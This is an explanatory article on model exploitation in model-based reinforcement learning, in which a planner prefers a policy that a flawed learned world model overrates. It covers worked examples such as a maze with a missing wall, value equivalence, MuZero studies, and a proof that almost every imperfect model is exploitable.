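# Model exploitation in reinforcement learning: when a learned world model prefers a policy that the real environment would reject

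## Planning with a learned model

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that acts in an environment, learns from reward which actions to take. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns a model that predicts what each action will lead to. It uses these predictions to choose its actions, or to practise in the model instead of the real environment. Model exploitation is a failure in which the agent finds behaviour that earns a lot of reward in the model only because the model's predictions are wrong, and that does badly in the real environment.

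### States, policies and value

The standard description of a decision problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which first defined model exploitation in terms of rankings, writes an MDP as (S, A, T, d₀, R, γ). S is the set of states the agent can be in, and A is the set of actions. In a maze, a state is the agent's cell and an action is a move in one of four directions. The transition model T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. "Markov" means that nothing earlier than the current state and action affects those probabilities. The starting distribution d₀ gives the probability that the agent begins in each state, and the reward function R assigns a number to each action in each state. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, shrinks later rewards, so a reward t steps ahead counts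 γᵗ times as much as the same reward now.

Leave out the rewards and what remains is the environment. Leave out the transition model and what remains is the task.

A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a rollout, which is a sequence of states, actions and rewards. The value of the policy is the discounted reward that it earns on average:

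J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

A policy's value is an average over everything random in the process, including the transitions, so it depends on T. The same policy on the same task can have different values under different transition models, so each model has its own ranking of the policies, called the policy ordering.

The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ), called the effective horizon, which is roughly how many steps ahead matter. At γ = 0.9 the effective horizon is 10, and a reward 50 steps away keeps about half a percent of its weight. At γ = 0.99 the effective horizon is 100.

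The agent usually does not know T. Model-free methods never estimate it and adjust the policy directly from the rewards the agent collects. Model-based methods fit an approximation of T, called the world model, to recorded experience. They do this by ordinary supervised learning. Each recorded step supplies a state, an action and the next state, and training adjusts the model until its predictions match the recorded next states as closely as possible.

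### Two ways to use a model

An agent can use its model when it chooses an action, or learn from the model beforehand. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls these decision-time planning and background planning.

Decision-time planning is a search over possible actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) describes one such system, PETS. At every time step, PETS draws many candidate action sequences, runs each through the model from the current state, and adds up the predicted rewards. It then draws new candidates that resemble the best ones. When the search ends, the agent carries out only the first action of the best sequence, observes the resulting state, and searches again from there. This procedure is called model predictive control. Because every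 search starts from a real state, prediction errors from one search do not carry over into the next.

Because the transition model contains no goal, it can be reused for a new task in the same environment with a new reward function. The drawback is that planning requires computation at every decision. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a planner that learned how to improve a candidate plan instead of following a fixed search rule. It needs 9 rollouts in the model per decision, while the strongest competing planner needs 9,000.

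In background planning, the agent trains a policy in advance on rollouts that the model generates, often called imagined rollouts. The policy can then act without any search. The idea goes back at least to Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture of 1990. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes Dyna as a single loop that couples real experience, model learning, planning and acting.

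*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced model-based policy optimization (MBPO), a widely used modern form of the idea. The algorithm picks a random state from the agent's real experience, runs the current policy in the model for a small number of steps k, and stores those steps. An ordinary model-free method then improves the policy on the stored steps as if they were real. Dyna is the case k = 1. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), once the model is accurate enough to trust, imagined steps often outnumber real ones in the updates by a factor of 5 to 20, and the real steps limit the effect of the model's errors.

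### What the model saves, and what it learns from

Real experience is hard to collect because each trial on a robot takes time and wears the machine, and a half-trained policy may be dangerous to run. With a model, the agent can turn a limited record of real steps into as many rollouts as the available computing power allows.

Planning with a learned model can greatly reduce the number of real samples needed. On half-cheetah, a standard benchmark in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to run, Chua and colleagues matched the final performance of two leading model-free methods with 8 times and 125 times fewer real samples. In *PILCO*, Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011) taught a physical cart to swing up a pendulum and balance it after a total of 17.5 seconds of interaction. However, Janner and colleagues note that earlier model-based methods learned fast but often ended up with worse policies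 than model-free ones, because the model's accuracy limited the quality of the policy.

A learned model's accuracy depends on where its data come from. Random behaviour can be enough for simple tasks. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, fitted their model to 10,000 rollouts of a random policy. Harder environments have regions that random behaviour never reaches. The usual remedy is a loop, which Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, treat as the standard approach. The current policy acts in the real environment, the new steps join the dataset, the model trains on the enlarged dataset, and the policy improves inside the model. Offline reinforcement learning has no such loop, so the agent has to learn everything from a fixed dataset, perhaps of human demonstrations.

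However the data are collected, they cover some states and actions well and others barely or not at all. A neural network still predicts a next state for the uncovered ones, but nothing in training has made that prediction match the real environment.

### A maze with a missing wall

*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026), a paper on repairing world models with human judgements, illustrates the result with a small maze. One route from start to goal follows the open corridors and takes 7 steps. The other takes 3 steps because it goes through a wall that the model has failed to learn.

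Suppose reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the attempt, and nothing else earns anything. Let γ = 0.9 and count the start as time 0. In the model, the wall route earns its reward at time 3, so its value is 0.9³ = 0.729. The open route earns its reward at time 7, so its value is only 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.478, and a planner that relies on the model picks the wall route.

In the real maze, a move into the wall leaves the agent in the same cell. The policy always chooses the same move in that cell, so the agent keeps pushing against the wall and never collects the reward.

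| Policy | Value in the model | Value in the real maze |
|---|---|---|
| Through the wall | 0.729 | 0 |
| Along the corridors | 0.478 | 0.478 |

A single wrong transition was enough to reverse the ranking. The model may predict every other move in the maze correctly, in which case it would score very well on a test of average accuracy. The reversal occurs for any discount factor γ strictly between 0 and 1, because γ³ > γ⁷ > 0. The first inequality puts the wall route first in the model, and the second puts it last in the real maze.

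Some errors of the same kind do less harm because they don't change the order of the policies. If the way through the wall took 9 steps instead of 3, the model would give it a value of 0.387. The true value is 0, but the corridors would still have the higher value in the model, as they do in reality, so the agent would take them.

Replanning after every step would not free the agent, because at the wall it would run the same search with the same model and get the same answer. New data could free it, because each failed push is recorded as a step that contradicts the model, and the next round of training can use that record. An agent trained offline first encounters the wall when it is deployed.

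### From "model bias" to "model exploitation"

Control researchers ran into this problem well before anyone trained large neural networks as world models. In 1996 Schneider, in *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning*, simulated a cart that had to carry an upright pole to a target position as fast as possible without dropping it. A planner that assumed the learned model was correct moved the cart safely from a distance of 12 units but crashed from further away. The best path in the model ran far from the 50 data points used to train the model. Schneider then had the planner account for the model's uncertainty about each outcome. From a distance of 17, this cautious version never dropped the pole, and it roughly halved the cost of the manoeuvre over three trials, with new data added after each. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* cites the paper as an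 early use of the word "exploit", but in Schneider's title the word refers to the designer making good use of the uncertainty estimates.

Deisenroth and Rasmussen used the term "model bias" for the built-in assumption that the learned model resembles the real environment closely enough. A small dataset is compatible with many different transition functions, and an algorithm that settles on one of them makes predictions that are "essentially arbitrary" away from the data, with full confidence. Their method, PILCO, instead kept a probability distribution over the possible functions and accounted for that uncertainty when planning.

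The term "model bias" attributes the problem to the model, but with deep learning, researchers paid more attention to the policy's role. Kurutach and colleagues found that policies trained inside neural-network models tended to "exploit" regions with too little data, and that the usual precautions against overfitting did not prevent this. Those precautions protect a model on states like the ones in its training data, but optimization steers the policy towards states where data are scarce. Ha and Schmidhuber's agent learned to stop the monsters from shooting in a video game simulated by its world model. They wrote that their world model "will be exploitable by the controller", the component that chooses actions. A year later, Janner and colleagues used "model exploitation" as a set phrase.

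They meant the gap between the return that the model predicts for a policy and the return that the policy earns in the real environment. In the maze, that gap is 0.729 for the wall route. A model that overrated every policy by the same amount would also have a gap, but the agent would still choose the right policy. The 2026 definition is therefore based on how the model ranks policies, not on how accurately it predicts their values.

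### World models in current use

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, the first agent to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft after learning from recorded data alone. The task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The agent improved its policy using only rollouts imagined by its world model, with a discount factor of γ = 0.997, which gives an effective horizon of about 333 steps. The model learned mostly from video with no record of the actions taken. Hafner and colleagues chose the offline setting with robots in mind, because practice in the real world is slow for robots and can be unsafe.

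Robotics developers now build controllers on top of video-prediction models. For *OpenWAM*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on more than 10,000 hours of robot video and coupled it to a component that outputs actions. The video training raised the success rate on LIBERO-Long, a benchmark of long manipulation tasks, from 68.4% to 97.8%. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (Chen, 2026) reports that existing models of this type often predict motion incorrectly in open-ended settings, and that the robot's actions then go wrong too. In *Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation*, Wang, Chou and colleagues present a simulator that generates data for training and evaluating robot policies. They let visitors to the project's website steer the simulated arms, and warn that the cloth will look strange if the arms are pushed somewhere the training data didn't cover.

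## What it means for a world model to be exploitable

The formal definition of model exploitation compares two transition models on the same task. In *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, transition models T and T′ are exploitable, relative to a policy set Π and a task, if Π contains two policies π and π′ such that

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

Here J_T(π) is the value of policy π when the transitions follow T. A value inversion, or reversal, occurs when π is strictly better than π′ under T but strictly worse under T′. The models T and T′ are unexploitable if the policy set Π contains no such pair of policies.

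The maze fits the definition. Let T be the real maze and T′ the model with the missing wall, and let π follow the corridors while π′ goes through the wall. The return of π is 0.478 in both, while the return of π′ is 0 in the real maze and 0.729 in the model, so π is better in the real maze and π′ is better in the model.

Both inequalities are strict, so a tie under either model does not count. If the model gave both routes the same value, a planner might still choose the wall, but there would be no inversion.

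Whether a model is exploitable depends on the policy set Π, because a single reversed pair of policies is enough to make it so. Adding policies to Π can create a reversed pair but never remove one, so two models that are unexploitable on Π are also unexploitable on every subset of it. If an engineer bans the wall route, Π no longer contains that reversed pair, but the model is as wrong as before.

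The task fixes the rewards, the starting distribution and the discount factor, so the two models differ only in their transitions. With another task, the same two models may rank policies the same way. At γ = 0, for instance, only the immediate reward counts, so transitions don't affect value and all models produce the same ranking. Anyone who reuses a world model with a new reward function therefore has to check again whether it is exploitable.

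The definition is also symmetric, because swapping T with T′ and π with π′ gives the same two inequalities. Neither model has to be the true one, so two learned models can be exploitable relative to each other, as can a simulator and a learned model. The definition requires only that a reversed pair exists, and a particular planner may never find it.

### Trivial and equivalent models

A model is trivial on Π if it gives every policy in Π the same value. Two models are equivalent on Π if they produce the same policy ordering, including ties, so that J₁(π) ≥ J₁(π′) exactly when J₂(π) ≥ J₂(π′) for every pair of policies in Π. There can be no inversion between two models if either is trivial on Π or if they are equivalent on Π.

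*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* illustrates these terms with a problem that has three states, s₀, s₁ and s₂, and two actions, a₀ and a₁. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each step in s₀ and 0 elsewhere, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and each state is equally likely at the start. Each policy in the set chooses a₀ with the same probability θ in every state. Under the first transition model, T₁, a₀ leads to s₀ with probability 0.7, 0.5 or 0.4, depending on the current state, while a₁ leads there with probability 0.1, so a policy's value rises with θ.

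The paper compares T₁ with several alternatives. In the trivial one, both actions have identical effects, so it makes no difference which the agent chooses. The equivalent one follows T₁ with probability 0.7 and otherwise picks the next state at random, which weakens the effect of the actions without changing its direction. Solving for the values at the two ends of the range gives:

| Transition model | Never a₀ (θ = 0) | Always a₀ (θ = 1) |
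|---|---|---|
| T₁ | 1.23 | 5.70 |
| Trivial alternative | 2.97 | 2.97 |
| Equivalent alternative | 1.86 | 4.85 |

The equivalent alternative overrates the worst policy by about half and underrates the best by 15%, but the order is intact.

A computer search over random transition matrices found exploitable alternatives. Under one, value falls as θ rises over the whole range, so every pair of policies is in the wrong order. Under another, value falls only while θ is below about 0.3, which puts fewer pairs in the wrong order but still makes the model exploitable.

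Some unexploitable pairs are neither trivial nor equivalent. Suppose three policies have true values 10, 5 and 4, and a model gives them 10, 5 and 5. The model ties the last two policies but doesn't reverse the order of any two. Such models would be useful because they are safe despite their imperfect ranking, but the theorem in the next section rules them out on large policy sets.

### Three small tests

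Small tables of values help show what the definition counts as a failure. Each row below lists the policies in the same order under the true dynamics and under the model.

| Model | True values | Model values | Exploitable? | Is the model's top policy truly best? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped | 10, 5, 4 | 10, 4, 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Flat | 10, 0 | 5, 5 | No | Only by luck |
| Inflated | 10, 5, 4 | 90, 80, 70 | No | Yes |

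The swapped model is exploitable because it ranks the second and third policies in the wrong order. A planner that compares all three will still choose the first and lose nothing. The reversal matters when the planner cannot choose the first policy, perhaps because its search never generates that policy or a safety rule forbids it. The planner then picks a policy worth 4 over one worth 5.

The flat model is trivial, so it cannot be exploitable, but it is useless for choosing between policies. A planner that breaks the tie with a coin flip loses 10 half the time. Unexploitability only requires that a model never rank the worse of two policies above the better one, so a model that rates all policies equally satisfies it.

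The inflated model is wrong by 66 to 80 on every policy, but it works as well as a perfect model for choosing among these three. It would fail if someone used its numbers for another purpose, such as running the robot only when the expected value is above 50.

### What a planner gains from an unexploitable model

Suppose the true dynamics and the model are unexploitable on Π, and that one policy, π̂, has a strictly higher value in the model than every other policy in Π. Then π̂ is also optimal within Π under the true dynamics. Any policy in Π with a higher true value than π̂ would have a lower value in the model, and unexploitability rules out such an inversion.

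The guarantee fails when policies tie for the highest model value, as the flat model shows, but a weaker one holds. Each tied policy has a strictly higher model value than any policy outside the tie, so it must be at least as good in reality. If Π has a truly best policy, the tied group therefore contains one, but the model's values don't distinguish it from the rest of the group.

The same reasoning covers planners that improve a policy step by step and may never reach the best one. Each time such a planner moves to a policy with a strictly higher value in the model, the true value stays the same or rises. With the swapped model, however, a planner that has the second policy and considers only the third will switch, and the true value drops from 5 to 4. A criterion that covers every pair of policies, including those ranked far below the best, is therefore useful.

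### Prediction accuracy

Researchers usually judge a world model by how closely its predictions match recorded data, but this measure doesn't show where the errors fall. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) tested how much the location of errors matters in a grid world where the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state. Six of them, such as the positions of the agent and the key, affect the outcome, and the other six describe distractions. The study added noise to the true dynamics of either group or both. Two of the resulting models had total errors within 1% of each other, but the planner succeeded in 97% of episodes with the model that had noise only on the distractions and in 37% with the one that had noise on both groups.

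Across 55 models, total error had a rank correlation of only −0.25 with success, where −1 would mean that lower error always went with more success. Error on the relevant numbers alone had a correlation of −0.84. Part of this difference comes from the experiment's design, because the planner read only the relevant numbers and noise elsewhere could not affect it. Outside a laboratory, there is no ready-made list of what is relevant, and when Wang and colleagues tried to estimate relevance from a learned model, they reported a negative result. Relevance also depends on the task. When they changed the task so that a previously irrelevant colour determined which goal was active, the ranking of the models reversed.

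A model can be correct on every recorded step and still mislead a planner. In *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, Aguilar Martín (2026) simulated a cart with a small reward to its left and a larger one to its right, behind a wall. The model lacked the wall but was otherwise exact. If a test compares the model with N random rollouts, and each has probability r of touching the wall, the probability that none touches it is (1 − r)ᴺ. For the most distant wall in the study, r was 0.0024, so a test with 100 rollouts would miss the error 79% of the time. The planner drove the cart into the wall in every episode.

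### Regret of the chosen policy

Regret measures the harm directly. It is the true value of the best policy minus the true value of the policy that the planner chose. For the swapped model and the inflated model it is 0, and for the flat model it is 0 or 10, depending on the tie-break. Aguilar Martín used a normalised version:

play cost = (J_truth − J_model) / (J_truth − J_rand)

J_truth is the planner's return when it plans with the true dynamics, J_model is its return when it plans with the learned model, and J_rand is the return of random actions, all measured in the true environment. A play cost of 0 means the model's errors did not reduce the planner's return, and 1 means the planner did no better than random actions. With the wall missing, the planner lost nearly all the return it could have gained over random actions.

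But regret depends on both the model and the planner. In the same cart problem, Aguilar Martín found that when the planner drew each action in a candidate sequence independently, the random pushes mostly cancelled out, so no candidate reached the distant reward. The faulty model and the true dynamics then ranked all the candidates identically, and regret alone would have made the model look harmless. Candidates that held one action for several steps exposed the fault, because this wider set of plans contained the reversed pair that the definition requires.

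Regret can also be high when the model is perfect. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of states in which one action out of ten moves the agent forward and any other makes success impossible. A search that samples 1,000 random action sequences from a perfect model has a 63% chance of finding a successful one when it looks three steps ahead, but only about a one in ten million chance when it looks ten steps ahead. A perfect model cannot reverse the ranking of any two policies, so all of that regret comes from the search.

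### Value equivalence

Value equivalence asks whether two models agree on the calculations that a planner performs. It is built on the Bellman update, the basic step in computing a policy's value. Start with any function v that assigns a number to each state, for example a rough guess at the reward still to come. For a policy π, the Bellman update replaces the guess at state s with

B_π[v](s) = E[r(s, A) + γv(S′)]

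where r is the reward, A is the action that π takes in s, and S′ is the next state. The new number is the expected immediate reward plus the discounted guess for the next state. Whatever the starting guess, repeating the update brings it closer and closer to the true value of π from every state.

Suppose the policy pushes forward from the cell in front of the wall missing from the model, with γ = 0.9 and v equal to 0.5 for this cell and 0.8 for the cell beyond. The agent stays put in the real maze, so the update gives 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, but it passes through in the model, where the update gives 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If v were 0.5 for both cells, the model's error would not change the update, which would be 0.45 either way.

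Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call two models value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if their Bellman updates agree for every policy and function in those sets. A model of limited size cannot reproduce everything, so it should use its capacity to represent what planning needs. They proved that ordinary training, which fits the model to recorded transitions, can fail to find a value-equivalent model even when one is available.

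Each added policy or function makes the requirement stricter. With 10 states and 4 actions, a transition model has 360 free parameters. If it must agree with the environment on 4 independent policies and 5 independent functions, at most 200 of them remain free. With the same 4 policies and 10 independent functions, only the true transition model meets the requirement.

Value equivalence gives no protection against exploitation if the sets are too small. For example, if every function v in the set is constant across states, the next state has no effect on the update, so any transition model passes the test, including the one with the missing wall.

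In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) removed the need to choose a set of functions. A model is proper value equivalent if it gives every policy in a chosen set its correct value from every state. Such a model ranks those policies as the real environment does, so it is also unexploitable on that set. An unexploitable model need not be proper value equivalent, because the inflated model ranks the policies correctly but gets every value wrong.

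When the chosen set contains all deterministic policies, those that always take the same action in a given state, the best policy in a proper value-equivalent model is also optimal in the real environment. The model may still be wrong about anything that doesn't affect value, such as the background of an image. But Grimm and colleagues point out that the guarantee is lost if even one deterministic policy is missing from the set. The missing policy may be the only optimal one, and the model could assign it too low a value.

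*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls its criterion, unexploitability, ordinal because only the order of the policies counts, and global because it covers the entire policy set. It calls value equivalence local. That description best fits one-step value equivalence. Proper value equivalence already compares complete values, and differs from unexploitability mainly because it requires those values to be equal, while unexploitability only forbids reversals in the order of policies. All of these criteria depend on what is chosen for inclusion. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) argues that this holds for evaluation in general, and that a model can be faithful only relative to a declared set of policies, value functions and outcomes.

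### Training a model to predict value

Value-aware model learning applies value equivalence to training. Its loss penalises the model for predicting a next state with the wrong value, rather than for predicting the wrong next state as an ordinary loss does, so the model can confuse two equally good states without penalty.

Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, found a flaw in the usual form of this loss when the model's predictions are random. The algorithm draws a next state from the model and squares the difference between its value and that of the recorded next state. On average, this adds a penalty equal to the variance of the model's own predictions, so training favours models whose predictions vary too little.

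A small example shows how this can reverse the ranking of two actions. Suppose a risky action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.7 and to a state worth 0 otherwise, for an average of 7. Let the model predict the good state with probability q. The state sampled from the model differs from the recorded one with probability 0.3q + 0.7(1 − q), and each mismatch adds 10² = 100 to the loss, so the expected loss is 70 − 40q. This is lowest at q = 1, where the model predicts the good state with certainty and values the risky action at 10. If a safe action is worth 8, the model ranks the risky action above it, even though the risky action is worth only 7 on average.

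The remedy is to draw at least two next states from the model, estimate the variance from them and subtract it. Voelcker and colleagues proved that this corrects the loss for training the model. They also showed that a deterministic model avoids the problem and can still predict the correct expected value one step ahead in a stochastic environment. In their experiments, however, stochastic models did better in some environments.

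In *VPFlow*, Hu and Xu (2026) train an agent from recorded data to reach any given goal. They train its model to predict only a score that depends on how many steps remain, rather than future states. They argue that planning requires the relative order of possible futures, which is close to the definition of unexploitability. On 17 datasets with numerical states, the average success rate was 63.2%, compared with 32.9% for the strongest comparable method without a model. The model's error in predicting its own next internal state was orders of magnitude larger than that of a version trained to predict it, and reducing that error lowered the success rate. However, the planner only considers actions similar to those in the data. The results are therefore good evidence that accurate state prediction is unnecessary for planning with such actions, but little evidence of how the model would rank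 unfamiliar plans.

### Which policies a MuZero-style model can evaluate

MuZero is the best-known system with a value-aware model, and it plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari games at a very high level. It turns each observation into a list of numbers called a hidden state, predicts how each action changes it, and searches over those predictions. Training compares the predicted rewards, values and action choices with targets from recorded games, and doesn't require the hidden state to reproduce the observation. Grimm and colleagues showed that, under mild assumptions, a low MuZero loss means a low error in proper value equivalence.

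Trained MuZero models are not value equivalent in practice. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland et al., 2023) trained 80 agents on three games and compared the rewards their models predicted with the real rewards. The predictions were almost exact a step or two ahead but got worse over longer horizons, even for the policy that had collected the training data. The errors were larger for action sequences that this policy rarely chose.

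In two of the three games, models saved early in training also made large errors about the policies that the same agent developed later. That limits planning, because a search cannot select a better policy if the model gives it a low value. He and colleagues measured errors in value and did not count reversals, but they also tested how well the models worked for search. MuZero normally concentrates its search on actions that a trained network suggests. When the researchers removed those suggestions, planning failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked somewhat, but far less well than the same search with the true dynamics.

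In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) translated MuZero's hidden states back into images and board positions. The predictions stayed close to the real games for about five steps, the number used in training, and then drifted, much more in Atari games than in Go. Planning compensated for many of these errors, but very large searches could still make MuZero play worse.

Newer systems for robot control have a similar limitation. *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) classes the TD-MPC family, which plans with a learned model and a learned value function, as MuZero-style. In these systems, the planner chooses the actions that go into the training data, while the value function learns to evaluate a separate policy network. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) traces large value errors to this mismatch, because training requires values for actions that the planner never took. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports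 a test on a simulated running dog, in which a value function from a version of TD-MPC2 trained without its planner evaluated a much stronger policy from another system. The value function rated the policy far too low and gave nearly the same value to every episode.

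## Why nearly every imperfect model is exploitable

With only three policies to compare, a model can give the two worst the same value and still never rank a worse policy above a better one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that on large policy sets, by contrast, two transition models avoid every such reversal only if one is trivial or the two are equivalent. The proof is short for policies that can depend on the past, and much longer for policies that depend only on the current state.

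### A coin flip before the first step

A stationary policy chooses its action from the current state alone, while a non-stationary policy can also use the time or earlier events. The 2026 paper's argument for non-stationary policies comes from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), which developed it for pairs of reward functions.

Suppose that T and T′ never reverse a pair of policies and that neither is trivial. Then some policy is best under both, namely the one with the highest value under T′ among those with the highest value under T. Any policy that did better under T′ would do worse under T, which would be a reversal. By the same reasoning, some policy is worst under both.

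Suppose the agent flips a biased coin before its first step, then follows the best policy from then on with probability λ and the worst policy otherwise. Under either model, the value of this mixture is λ times the best value plus (1 − λ) times the worst. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the mixture's value covers the full range from worst to best in both models, so the mixtures provide a common scale for measuring all other policies.

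Suppose values range from 0 to 10 under T and from 20 to 40 under T′, and some policy π has value 5 under T and 36 under T′. Then π is 50% of the way up the range under T and 80% under T′. The mixture with λ = 0.65 has values 6.5 and 33, so it ranks above π under T and below π under T′. Such a reversal can be avoided only if π is at the same percentage under both models. If that holds for every policy, the two models order the policies identically, which makes them equivalent.

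When all non-stationary policies are allowed, two transition models are exploitable unless one of them is trivial or the two are equivalent (Proposition 1 of the 2026 paper). The proof has the agent flip a coin and stick to the outcome, which takes some memory. Skalse and colleagues let a policy depend on the whole history, which provides enough memory because the agent's past actions show how the coin landed. The non-stationary policies of the 2026 paper depend only on the current state and the time. Such a policy cannot in general reproduce the same coin flip under two different transition models, so the proof borrowed from Skalse and colleagues needs their wider definition. The main theorem concerns stationary policies and doesn't rely on this step.

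### Why the coin flip fails for stationary policies

Mixing the action probabilities of two stationary policies can produce a policy whose value is not between theirs. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a hallway where the agent moves left or right. Suppose there is an exit three steps away on either side, reaching one gives a reward of 1, and γ = 0.9. "Always left" and "always right" each have the value 0.9³ = 0.729. An agent that flips a coin once and sticks to the result also gets 0.729, but a stationary policy can't do this because it has no memory of the flip. It can only choose left or right at random at every step. An agent that does this needs nine steps on average to get out, and its value is about 0.464.

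So the proof needs another handle on how value depends on the action probabilities, and the Bellman equation provides one. Write V(s) for the value of a policy π when it starts from state s. These values are the ones that the Bellman update for π leaves unchanged. That gives one equation per state, and the whole system is

V = r_π + γP_πV, or (I − γP_π)V = r_π

Here r_π lists the expected immediate reward in each state, P_π gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another under π, and I is the identity matrix. These are linear equations with one unknown per state. Cramer's rule, a formula for solving such systems, gives each unknown as one determinant divided by another. A determinant is a sum of products of matrix entries, and every entry is a linear expression in the action probabilities, so both determinants are polynomials in those probabilities. The denominator is never zero,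 because γ is less than 1. The policy's value J averages V over the starting states, so it is also a ratio of polynomials, which is Lemma 1 of the paper.

The three-state problem from the previous section, where the agent earns 1 for each step in s₀, gives a small example. Take the transition model T₁ and the policies that play a₁ in s₁ and s₂, and play a₀ with probability p in s₀. Solving the equations gives

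J(p) = 37 / (30 − 16.2p)

The value rises from 1.23 at p = 0 to 2.68 at p = 1. At p = 0.5 it is 1.69, well below the halfway point of 1.96, so the graph is curved. Müller and Montúfar (2021), in *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs*, had already used Cramer's rule in this way for a wider class of problems, in which the agent may see only part of the state. They also showed that when the agent sees the full state, the degree of the polynomials is at most the number of states in which the policies differ. In the example the policies differ in one state, so p appears only to the first power.

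The proof relies on the rigidity of ratios of polynomials. If such a ratio is zero throughout some small region, it is zero everywhere. The relation between two models on a small region of policies therefore determines their relation on all policies. General smooth functions lack this property, since they can be flat in one region and climb in another.

### Policy sets with volume

The theorem applies to any policy set that contains an "open subset". In the three-state problem, a stationary policy is defined by three numbers, the probabilities of a₀ in s₀, s₁ and s₂. Each policy is therefore a point in a cube whose eight corners are the deterministic policies. A policy set contains an open subset if a ball, however small, fits inside it. The action probabilities of the policy at the ball's centre can then all change slightly, in any combination, without the policy leaving the set. Skalse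 and colleagues describe such a set as having "volume" in policy space.

The policies in the previous section gave a₀ the same probability θ in every state, so they formed the diagonal of the cube. That set is infinite but has no volume, because no ball fits inside a line. The set of the cube's eight corners has no volume either.

With |S| states and |A| actions, a policy has |S|(|A| − 1) free parameters, since the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The policies that give every action a positive probability in every state form the interior of the policy space, and most of the proof concerns these policies.

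### When two models disagree locally

The gradient of J at a policy is the direction in which small changes to the action probabilities raise the value fastest. Each transition model has its own value function, so every policy has two gradients to compare, ∇J₁ and ∇J₂.

Lemma 2, the local inversion lemma, applies when changing a policy π in some direction v helps under the first model and hurts under the second. Small steps forwards and backwards along v give the policies π + tv and π − tv. For small t, the difference between their values is close to 2t⟨∇J₁, v⟩ under the first model, which is positive, and close to 2t⟨∇J₂, v⟩ under the second, which is negative. The approximation errors shrink faster than t, so for small enough t the differences keep these signs and the two policies form a reversed pair. The set of policies has to be open so that both steps stay inside it.

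Each model defines a landscape over the same map of policies, where the height at each point is that policy's value under the model. A contour line of each landscape runs through every point. If the two lines cross, they cut the surroundings into four sectors, and in two of these one landscape rises while the other falls. If the lines run along each other but have opposite uphill sides, every step up in one landscape is a step down in the other. Lemma 2 gives a reversal in both cases. In the only remaining case, the two gradients point in the same direction, and no small step raises one landscape while lowering the other.

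### When two models agree locally

Lemma 3, the global equivalence lemma, deals with this last possibility and is the hard part of the proof. If two non-trivial value functions have gradients in the same direction throughout some open set, however small, they are equivalent on all stationary policies.

The agreement first has to spread from the small set to the whole interior. The expression

|∇J₁|²|∇J₂|² − ⟨∇J₁, ∇J₂⟩²

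is zero exactly when the gradients lie along the same line. It is itself a ratio of polynomials, and it is zero on the small set, so by rigidity it is zero everywhere in the interior.

Two gradients on the same line could still point the same way at one policy and opposite ways at another. To switch without a jump, one of them would have to shrink to zero along the way. The paper rules this out by using visit counts, which record how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. A policy's value is the sum of its visit counts weighted by the rewards, so plotted over visit counts it is a tilted plane, which has no flat spots. In the interior, visit counts and action probabilities determine each other smoothly, so there are no flat spots over action probabilities either.

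Even if the gradients are aligned everywhere, two distant policies might have the same value under the first model and different values under the second. Proposition 4 rules this out by showing that all interior policies with a given value form a single connected set. This holds because the possible visit counts form a convex body, and the visit counts of policies with a given value form a flat slice through it, which is always connected. *Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2023) contains a related result, that the policies whose value is at least a given number form a connected set, and extends it to policies represented by a class of neural networks.

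By Proposition 4, a path along which J₁ is constant connects the two distant policies. This path is always perpendicular to ∇J₁, and therefore to ∇J₂, which points in the same direction. J₂ is then also constant along the path, so the two policies have equal values under both models. J₂ therefore depends on the policy only through J₁, and because the gradients point in the same direction, J₂ increases whenever J₁ does. The two models rank all interior policies identically, and by continuity this agreement extends to the deterministic policies on the boundary.

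### The theorem

Theorem 1 combines the two lemmas to show that two value functions J₁ and J₂ always have a reversal if they are non-trivial and non-equivalent on a policy set that contains an open subset. If their gradients point in different directions anywhere on the open subset, Lemma 2 gives a reversal. If they never do, the functions are equivalent by Lemma 3, which contradicts the assumption. Corollary 1 applies this result to transition models and shows that every non-trivial, non-equivalent pair is exploitable on any policy set that contains an open subset.

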